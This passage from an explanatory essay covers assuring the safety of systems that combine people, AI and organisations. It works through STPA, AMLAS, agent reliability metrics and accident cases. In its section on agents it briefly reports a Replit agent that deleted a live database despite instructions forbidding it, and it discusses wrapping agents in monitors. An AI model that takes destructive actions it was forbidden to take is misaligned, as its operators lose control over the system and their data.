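# Assuring the safety of systems made of people and AI

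## What it means to assure a system of people and AI

In safety engineering, assurance means using argument and evidence to give people justified confidence that a system has a stated property, usually safety. When an organisation uses an AI system, the AI is rarely the only thing that needs assuring. A doctor, caseworker or driver acts on its output, and the organisation decides how many people are on duty and what rules they follow. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the AI, the person and the organisation together.

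Researchers call such an arrangement a socio-technical system, in which people, technology and organisation interact to produce the outcome. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the AI version as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The idea comes from studies of coal mining. Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied pits in North West Durham for the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a British research body. Their *Socio-Technical Approach* traces the idea to the institute's first mining study, which Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published in 1951. Mines were then bringing in machinery for the "longwall" method of cutting coal. According to Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a web summary of the 1951 study, the change broke up the small self-organising groups of miners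 on which both safety and output had depended. Trist and Bamforth concluded that an organisation has to design its technical and social sides together.

### A flag on a head scan

For example, a hospital might send patients with head injuries for a CT scan, a set of X-ray slices through the skull. The scans join a queue to be read by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. An AI tool analyses each scan as it arrives and flags those with suspected bleeding, which then move to the front of the queue. A senior radiologist audits finished diagnoses. The hospital sets the staffing and the rules for using the tool.

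*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same arrangement, but its tool also highlights suspect regions of the image and gives a probability score. A plain triage tool does less. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* limits such software to triage and notification. Under the US regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, the software also does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient.

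Reordering the queue is meant to reduce delays. Bleeding inside the skull carries rates of illness and death of up to 40% within 30 days, particularly when diagnosis or treatment comes late, according to *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Safety engineers begin from what must not happen and work backwards. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards in complex systems, define a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as a death, an injury or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A safety constraint is a condition the system must keep to so that the hazard does not arise, and the analyst usually gets it by turning the hazard round. In their notation, the hospital's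 list might start like this:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting disability from a bleed that doctors could have treated in time.
- H-1: A scan that shows a time-critical condition lies unread for longer than treatment can wait. [L-1]
- SC-1: The department must read every such scan within that time. [H-1]
- SC-2: If a scan has waited too long, someone must notice and get it read at once. [H-1]

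H-1 deliberately leaves out the tool, because "the tool misses a bleed" is only one cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who writes a cause down as the hazard will tend to overlook the other causes, which here include a short-staffed night and a scan that never reached the server. A hazard also doesn't always lead to a loss. Many patients whose scans go unread for three hours turn out to have no bleed. But the hospital can't control which patients arrive with one, so it has to control how long scans wait to be read.

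Nobody knows which scans show a time-critical condition until someone has read them, so in practice SC-1 has to limit the wait for every head scan, flagged or not.

No single part of the hospital can keep the wait under that ceiling. The wait depends on how fast scans arrive, how many radiologists are on shift, how long each reading takes and how the tool reorders the queue. It is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts interact, and nobody can determine it by examining each part separately. Leveson and Thomas consider safety an emergent property too.

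Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measured an emergent property of this kind at one academic hospital, with a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. They compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after the tool was introduced. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. With the same tool, the time fell by only 2.8 minutes on nights, weekends and holidays, a change that was not statistically significant. A queueing model with three radiologists on duty predicted reductions of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. In that model, a fourth radiologist during working hours would have removed nearly all of the benefit.

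The researchers had to drop 5,327 scans because the hand-entered scan time was later than the report time. The uncertainty ranges for working hours and off-hours overlap, and the number of radiologists on duty was the department's own estimate, so the workload explanation relies on the model. The mechanism is still plausible, because moving a scan up the queue saves almost no time when hardly any others are waiting.

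### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on whether the whole system avoids losses. The two are easy to confuse because most accidents in simple machines start with something breaking.

Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more generally that software contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour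 is unsafe. She does not deny that component failures still cause accidents, but she objects that the older methods look for little else.

The hospital can fail in the same way. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, averaged the accuracy of twelve FDA-cleared bleed-detection tools. Average sensitivity, the share of bleeds a tool flags, was 93.6%, and average specificity, the share of bleed-free scans it leaves unflagged, was 93.4%. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites similar figures from clinical use, with sensitivity of 92 to 98.1% and specificity of 89.7 to 96%. If 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, a tool with the average accuracy flags about 94 of them and misses the other six, and it wrongly flags about 59 of the 900 scans without a bleed.

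Suppose one of those six belongs to a patient whose scan is next in line on a busy afternoon. Four flagged scans arrive and go ahead of it, one or two of them false alarms. The radiologist reads all four correctly and in the required order, taking ten minutes on each. She reaches the unflagged scan forty minutes later than she would have without the tool, and sees the bleed at once. If the bleed could not wait that long, the patient is harmed even though the tool performed within its specification, the radiologist made no error and the shift was fully staffed. The senior radiologist who audits diagnoses will find that this one was correct.

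Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA simulated this effect on a larger scale. They put each simulated brain scan into two parallel queues, one in order of arrival and one reordered by AI tools, with a single radiologist reading. One tool checked for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeding, which occurs under the brain's outer membrane. No tool checked for subarachnoid bleeding, which is also urgent and lies closer to the brain. Patients with the two targeted conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid bleeding waited considerably longer.

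How much longer the other patients wait depends on the settings. In a simpler run, with only the artery tool in a moderately busy clinic, patients with subdural bleeding waited less than about 15 minutes longer when the tool was set to help artery patients most. They waited about 50 minutes longer when a looser threshold produced many more false alarms. These delays are simulated and no clinic has yet confirmed them. They are also about as large as they can get, because the simulation has only one radiologist. Some delay for other patients is hard to avoid, however, since reordering a queue creates no extra reading time.

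When the researchers loosened the subdural tool's threshold, its false alarms moved more patients with subarachnoid bleeding up the queue. The tool was not meant for these patients and had at first delayed them, but with enough false alarms they waited less than they would have without it. Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Slides from the systems-engineering body INCOSE likewise separate "unsafe but not unreliable" from "unreliable but not unsafe". A tool that crashes overnight would be unreliable but not unsafe, provided that the queue goes back to order of arrival and the hospital has not cut its staff because it has the tool.

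Leveson and Thomas say that the hospital could test each part thoroughly and add up the results only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, with no feedback loops among them. Radiologists do not meet that condition. In one study that *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers, the median reading took 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the AI had raised a false alarm, and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it had missed a bleed. Reading speeds measured before the tool arrived are therefore the wrong ones to use in calculations about work with the tool. Mastrianni and colleagues assume in their model that AI leaves reading times unchanged, so the model may understate the effect of errors.

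### Claim, argument and evidence

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Judging whether a risk is "unacceptable" requires deciding whose risk it is and what they get in return. Habli treats this as a social question in which patients or their representatives should have a part. Because the definition concerns the "use" of AI, an assurance claim has to cover the setting in which the software is used as well as the software itself.

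An assurance effort has three elements. The claim states the property, for instance that this hospital reads every head scan within an hour. The evidence is whatever people have measured, tested or observed. The argument connects the two, and people often leave it unstated. For the one-hour claim, the argument might be that the tool flags at least nine in ten bleeds on this hospital's own scanners, that the roster supplies enough radiologists to keep unflagged scans under the hour on the busiest shift, and that the audit covers waiting times as well as diagnoses, so it will reveal a slip in either within weeks. The first step needs evidence from a trial on local scans, the second needs timestamps from the image archive, and the third needs audit records. Writing the argument down makes it clear that the manufacturer's accuracy study supports only the step about flagging, and only if the hospital's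 patients resemble the ones in the study.

Leveson distrusts much of what is called assurance. She argues that changing a complex design costs so much once it is finished that the people assessing it are under pressure to find no serious problem. She cites the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed at Kandahar in 2006, where the accident report found that assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. Her criticism applies to assurance that starts late and seeks only evidence of safety, but it applies less to the form of claim, argument and evidence, which a team can begin while the system is still being designed.

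Engineers also separate two kinds of checking. Verification asks whether a thing meets its specification. Validation asks whether a thing that meets its specification does what people need in the place where they use it. For the tool, verification means running it on scans with known diagnoses and counting its hits and misses. Validation means finding out whether patients with bleeds get treated sooner at this hospital, and whether other patients pay for it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* makes the same point about head-CT tools: their value depends on workflow, on how often false alerts interrupt people and on how clinicians interpret the output, as well as on accuracy. (Machine-learning researchers often say "validation" for a test on held-out data, which in engineering terms is closer to verification.)

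The lander's software could have passed every verification test against its written requirements. Leveson holds that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, and if so, verification alone will miss them. AI makes this harder because its specifications often lack detail. Habli describes a gap between what people intend when they deploy an AI system and the concrete specification that developers build to. For example, the intention to "find bleeds" doesn't specify how small a bleed the system must detect, on which scanners, or how much longer other patients in the queue can wait as a result.

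### Where the approaches part

People in the field disagree about what to assure. Some start with the AI component and want strong evidence about it alone before anyone relies on it. Leveson and her followers want to assure control over the whole system, and use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. Others treat radiologists, their AI tool and the hospital as one social machine, in which people and computers each carry out parts of a joint process, and hold that the collective needs assuring. Another approach assures one deployment at a time through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

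Four questions about assuring these systems are in dispute. The first is which safety properties anyone can measure, since a tool's sensitivity is far easier to measure than the harm done by a delay. The second is whether anyone can credibly quantify the risk of the whole system. The third is whether human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and stepping in, makes the whole system safer or adds another way for it to fail. The fourth is whether tests before deployment predict what the system will do once people depend on it.

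## The case for assuring the AI component first

People who want to assure the AI component first usually accept that it is only part of the system, but they argue that nobody can trust the whole without good grounds for trusting that part. *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (University of York, 2021) reports the view of the university's own researchers that engineers cannot assure a system's safety without explicitly establishing justified confidence in its machine learning. Older safety engineering takes a similar approach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power break a claim about the whole system into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions, and give evidence for each.

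### Why start with the part

Tests of the AI alone are quick and easy to repeat. Once a team has a thousand head scans with agreed diagnoses, it can run them through the tool overnight, then again after an update, and through a competitor's tool for comparison. By contrast, to compare two staffing rules on real patients, a hospital department has to use each one for months, and the patients and staff will have changed in between.

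A component fault also has someone responsible for fixing it. Suppose the tool keeps missing bleeds on scans from one make of scanner. The manufacturer can look through the misses, spot the pattern, collect more scans of that kind and retrain the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe the same process for an image classifier that fails more often in bright sunlight, where the developers go back and gather more sunny images. But when a patient with a bleed waits forty minutes too long behind four correctly read scans, the manufacturer, the radiologist and the person who drew up the roster can all show that they did their jobs.

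The same tool may run in thousands of hospitals, so one fix helps all of them, while a better night roster helps one. (A new fault spreads just as widely, which is another reason to test hard before release.)

The argument is strongest where people do little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. It distinguishes agents that assist a person from agents whose output is the final action. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, whereas an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If nobody reviews an agent's actions, there is little left to assure except its own behaviour and the permissions its operator grants.

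### From hazard to test result

The pass mark for a component test has to come from the hazards of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues divide AMLAS, a method for deriving that pass mark, into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team writes part of a safety argument for the component. The first stage uses a hazard analysis of the whole system, so the team can't begin without one.

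For the head-CT tool, the system hazard is H-1, a time-critical scan left unread for too long. The hospital's list might continue from there as follows, with invented numbers:

- R-1 (allocated requirement): When a head scan shows bleeding, the tool shall flag it before a radiologist picks the next scan. [H-1]
- M-1 (model requirement): The model shall flag at least 90% of bleeds and at most 7% of bleed-free scans, on each of the hospital's three scanner models and with the head tilted by up to 15 degrees. [R-1]
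- D-1 (data requirement): The scans shall come from those three scanner models, cover every type of bleeding, and carry diagnoses that three specialists have agreed. [M-1]
- T-1 (test evidence): On 300 bleeds that the developers have never seen, the model flags 285. [M-1]

Getting from H-1 to R-1 takes the most judgement. The team works out how the tool could contribute to the hazard, either by leaving a bleed unflagged or by flagging clean scans and so pushing other patients back. It then decides how much of the protection has to come from the tool. Hawkins and colleagues accept a lighter requirement if something that doesn't use machine learning also protects against the hazard, such as a timer that moves any scan to the front after forty minutes. The team should also consider people who act as a fallback and their known weaknesses, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated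 advice even when other information contradicts it. R-1 contains no accuracy figure, because at this level any technology that flagged bleeds in time would meet the requirement.

Nobody can measure risk directly on a model, so M-1 restates R-1 in quantities that a developer can count and test. Hawkins and colleagues always require both a level of performance and a level of robustness, meaning the range of conditions over which that performance must hold. The limit on false alarms is a safety requirement here because a false alarm delays another patient. To check that M-1 supports R-1, experts can review it, or the team can simulate a system whose component meets M-1 and observe the outcome. The queue simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues would suit this well because they could show whether a 7% false-alarm rate leaves patients with other urgent conditions waiting too long.

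The data need their own requirements because a model learns what to do from examples. In AMLAS, these requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Accuracy includes the accuracy of the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists settled each diagnosis by adjudication instead of a majority vote. As an example of imbalance, they cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

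Independent testers then try to make the model fail, using scans kept from the developers. In the example, the tool flags 285 of 300 bleeds, or 95%, with a statistical margin of about 92% to 97%, so it passes overall. But M-1 requires 90% for each scanner model. If one of the three supplied only 30 of the bleeds and the tool flagged 28, the margin would be about 79% to 98%, and the testers would need more scans before they could say the tool passes. Mathematical proof can supplement testing, though its results are often hard to interpret. As Hawkins and colleagues note, a proof that small changes in pixel values won't alter a network's answer is little evidence of how well the network works in rain.

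### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Even a tool that meets M-1 may miss one bleed in ten. Developers can reduce the harm from such errors with intrinsic safeguards, which are part of the model's learned behaviour, or external ones, which are separate checks around the model. Training a model on scans rotated one degree at a time, up to 15 degrees, is an intrinsic safeguard because the model learns to tolerate a tilted head. In an external safeguard described by Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result over several camera frames, so one bad frame can't decide the result by itself.

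An intrinsic safeguard stays with the model wherever it is used, and it may work in cases that nobody listed in advance. But testers can check only a sample of its behavior, and retraining can weaken it without anyone noticing. This is a bigger worry when another company owns the model. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on large language models that a third party can change without notice, which undermines the usual assumption that the version in use is the one that passed testing.

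External checks can be simple enough to verify, and they stay in place when the model changes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest wrapping an agent that nobody can verify in small verified components, which might enforce a rule like "never delete files outside the working directory". They leave open which properties a wrapper can check and what should happen after it rejects an action. They also warn that a monitor that is an AI agent has the same reliability problems as the agent it watches. For the head-CT tool, a simple wrapper could reject files from unapproved scanners, but it could not find a missed bleed. The timer would help a patient whose bleed was missed, because it limits the wait whatever the model has concluded.

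### Measuring how reliable an agent is

An agent that rebooks flights has no single sensitivity figure, so developers usually report its average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose four further dimensions, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Consistency means behaving the same way when someone repeats a task. Robustness means holding up when conditions vary. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, means how often the agent breaks the rules set for it and how much harm results.

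The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 others because of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked agents to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model judged rule violations.

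The scores below are the lowest and highest among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to compute it | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
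| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's, divided by the longer length | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread (standard deviation ÷ mean) of cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed formats and interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
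| | Prompts | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, across bands of confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | 0.43–0.84 |
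| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1), over tasks with a violation | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency takes some getting used to. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five scores a perfect 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues defend this on the ground that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage than failures at random, since users can learn which tasks to keep away from the agent. (An earlier formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Four readers noticed independently, which illustrates one advantage of component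 tests: outsiders can check them.)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, and accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

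That comparison needs some care because 12 of the 15 agents score above 0.9 on robustness, which leaves a third of the overall score little room to rise. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss an earlier round of tests. They grant that a straight-line projection would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they doubt that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also respond to the objection that high enough accuracy would make reliability irrelevant. They say this would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work.

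The discrimination scores are harder to dismiss. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. A supervisor who checked only the answers the agent was least sure of would catch few more errors than one who checked the same number at random. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, and these scores don't show whether those models have the same problem.

### How far context can go into a requirement

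One objection is that any specification assumes a context of use. Flagging 90% of bleeds may be enough with three radiologists on duty but too little with one. People who see safety as an emergent property make this objection most strongly.

Writing the context into the requirements answers much of this objection. Hawkins and colleagues require a written description of the operating environment. For a cancer-screening tool, it has to cover the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output. The system must then monitor the key assumptions while it runs. If a pedestrian detector is only fit for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The hospital could likewise specify its scanners, its minimum staffing and its usual share of scans with bleeds, and go back to reading scans in order of arrival whenever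 any of these no longer matched the specification.

It works for daylight because a pedestrian detector has no effect on when the sun sets, but radiologists respond to the tool. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the average tool leaves 847 unflagged, and six of those show a bleed, or about one in 141. Radiologists who find that unflagged scans are nearly always clean may start to read them faster or put them off. If the manufacturer improves the tool so that it misses only two bleeds, the figure becomes about one in 420, and radiologists have more reason to do this. Managers may also decide that they can do without one of the night radiologists because the tool is so good. So the context depends partly on how good the component is, and nobody can describe it fully until people have worked with the tool for a while.

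AMLAS tells the team to allow for automation bias, but the team would have to know how large the effect will be in that department. The hospital could estimate it later by timing how long radiologists spend on unflagged scans or by slipping in scans with known bleeds. The manufacturer could not have obtained this evidence by testing the tool alone, because it is about the department. Rabanser and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply that definition to agents, partly because an agent's conditions shift as its users' behaviour drifts. Hawkins and colleagues deal with the problem by explicitly assuming, in their argument for the component, that the requirements handed down are correct. They leave it to the safety case for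 the whole system to show that they are.

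## Safety as control over the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks most of the safety work lies in getting the requirements right, a step that AMLAS leaves to others. In her view, accidents happen when the people, software and institutions that should keep a system within its safety constraints fail to do so. They can lose control because a part breaks, or because a misleading monthly report leads a manager to cut the night shift.

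Older hazard analysis usually treats an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Engineers then put barriers between the events or estimate how likely each one is. Leveson and Thomas accept that this suited electromechanical machines, but it assumes that failures happen at random, and software and human failures don't. Some accidents also involve no failure. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the soft touchdown and the crosswind kept the switches that sense weight on the wheels from activating. Without their signal, the thrust reversers, which use engine power for braking, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

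In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same case about AI. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) One of their examples is a model that US healthcare providers used to select high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill someone was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

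### Controllers and what they believe

The basic unit of STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of how accidents happen, is the control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, takes control actions that affect a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a set of rules and a process model, which is its current representation of the process. This model may be a person's set of beliefs or just a single value stored by a program.

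Thomas (2024), Leveson's co-author, describes the Mars Polar Lander crash using such a loop. The feedback was a false touchdown signal, which changed the software's process model to "on the ground".

Missing feedback can mislead people too. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder. The best solution was to change the software so that pilots got the feedback they expected, rather than to buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

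Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. He applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud in a process that included a risk-classification system. That system used illegitimate inputs. Nobody had modelled how a false accusation would affect a family, and no safeguard stopped such accusations.

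Most controllers also answer to a controller above them. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a layered model of risk management with government at the top, then regulators, the company, its managers, its staff and the work itself. Laws and instructions pass down through the layers, and reports pass back up. Every layer is under pressure to save money and effort, and a saving that looks harmless in one layer may use up a safety margin that another relies on. As Dobbe relates, Rasmussen found that defences tend to degenerate "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating", so that many accidents were waiting to happen. But he thought this decline was predictable, so an organisation can look out for it.

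Reports have to change what the upper layers do. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

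### STPA on the head scan

STPA is the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP. The analyst lists losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and works out how each could come about. The hospital already has its loss (L-1, death or disability from a treatable bleed), its main hazard (H-1, a time-critical scan left unread for too long) and two constraints. Its control structure might look like this, in simplified and invented form:

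| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Manufacturer | Clear the tool for sale; restrict its use; order a recall | Accuracy studies, malfunction reports |
| Manufacturer | Tool | Set the threshold for a flag; issue updates | Test results, complaints |
| Hospital management | Radiology department | Set the budget; approve the tool | Costs, average reporting time |
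| Head of department | Radiologists | Set the roster; set rules for using the tool; call in a second radiologist | Audit of diagnoses, number of flagged scans waiting |
| Radiologist | Reading of scans | Read a scan; report it; phone the emergency doctor | Images, flags, order of the queue |
| Tool | Order of the queue | Move a scan to the front | Images |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. In this structure, the head of department has to keep every wait under the ceiling but hears only about diagnoses and flagged scans. Nobody gets a report on how long the unflagged scans have waited.

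A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For two of the actions above, the analyst might write:

| | Radiologist reads a scan | Head of department calls in a second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | UCA-1: She does not open an unflagged scan with a bleed while treatment can still help. [H-1] | UCA-5: He calls nobody in when unflagged scans are close to the ceiling. [H-1] |
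| Taken when it does harm | UCA-2: She reads a routine follow-up scan while a new head injury waits. [H-1] | UCA-6: He calls in the person due on the morning shift, which then runs short. [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: She reads four false alarms before an unflagged bleed. [H-1] | UCA-7: He calls someone in after waits have already passed the ceiling. [H-1] |
| Too short or too long | UCA-4: She stops looking at an unflagged scan before she has seen every slice. [H-2] | UCA-8: He sends the second radiologist home while the queue is still long. [H-1] |

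UCA-4 doesn't fit H-1, because a scan no longer counts as unread once someone has half read it and reported on it. The team has to add a hazard, H-2, in which doctors act as though a patient with a time-critical condition does not have one. Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to reveal new hazards like this.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action:

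- LS-1 (staffing): After the tool arrives, the average reporting time falls. Management sees only the average and removes one of the two night radiologists. One night a road accident brings in a dozen patients. The head of department checks the queue from home, sees two flagged scans and calls nobody in. An unflagged scan with a bleed waits 90 minutes. [UCA-5]
- LS-2 (mistaken belief): The radiologist believes that the tool has checked every scan in the queue, so that no flag means no bleed found. But the tool rejects all scans from a newly installed scanner, and the queue shows those without a flag too. She leaves one of them until last, and it shows a bleed. [UCA-1]

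From these the team derives further constraints:

- SC-3: Management must judge the night roster by the longest waits at night, with flagged and unflagged scans counted separately. [LS-1]
- SC-4: The queue must alert the head of department when any head scan has waited 40 minutes. [LS-1]
- SC-5: The queue must distinguish scans that the tool has checked from scans that it has not. [LS-2]

LS-2 starts with a sensible safeguard, a wrapper for the tool that rejects files from unapproved scanners. A component test would confirm that the wrapper works, but it becomes dangerous because of how the radiologist interprets a missing flag. SC-5 changes the display instead of telling her to be more careful, because a warning to her would leave the next radiologist with the same misleading queue. This follows one of the lessons Dobbe takes from Leveson, that operator error is a product of the environment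 in which people work.

Analysts also write scenarios in which a controller takes the right action but the action does not have its intended effect. For instance, the radiologist may phone about a bleed after the doctor who ordered the scan has gone home.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Control failed in several layers at once in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people within five months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

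The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. When that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down.

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Denpasar, Indonesia. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the use of the cutout switches. The next day's crew therefore lacked information that could have helped them. On their flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft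 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

In STAMP's terms, several controllers had an incorrect model of what they controlled. MCAS was using the wrong angle of attack. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it. Boeing's engineers made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing presented the system's record on a military tanker to the regulator as sufficient evidence, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. They attribute this to business pressure.

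A part failed in both accidents, so neither is a pure example of an unsafe system made of working parts. An engineer using an older method could have asked what happens if the one sensor fails, and might have insisted on using both. But the answer also depends on what the crew does next, and Boeing relied on an assumption about how crews would respond. Inexperience is a weak alternative explanation, since both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Maintenance is harder to dismiss, because photographs that supposedly documented the Lion Air sensor repair turned out to show a different aircraft.

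Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took that as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed. A STAMP analyst would agree, because STAMP treats the regulator as part of the control structure and its rules as control actions, which can be inadequate.

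### Five sources of risk in one crash

The 737 MAX's software followed fixed rules, but Macrae (2022) studied an accident involving AI in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". After each change the software could no longer use her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. By then a crash was imminent, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation because the company assumed the human operator would step in. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, braked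 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Macrae labelled every contributing factor in 48 official, corporate and press reports and grouped the labels into five domains. He calls the result SOTEC, after the domains' initials.

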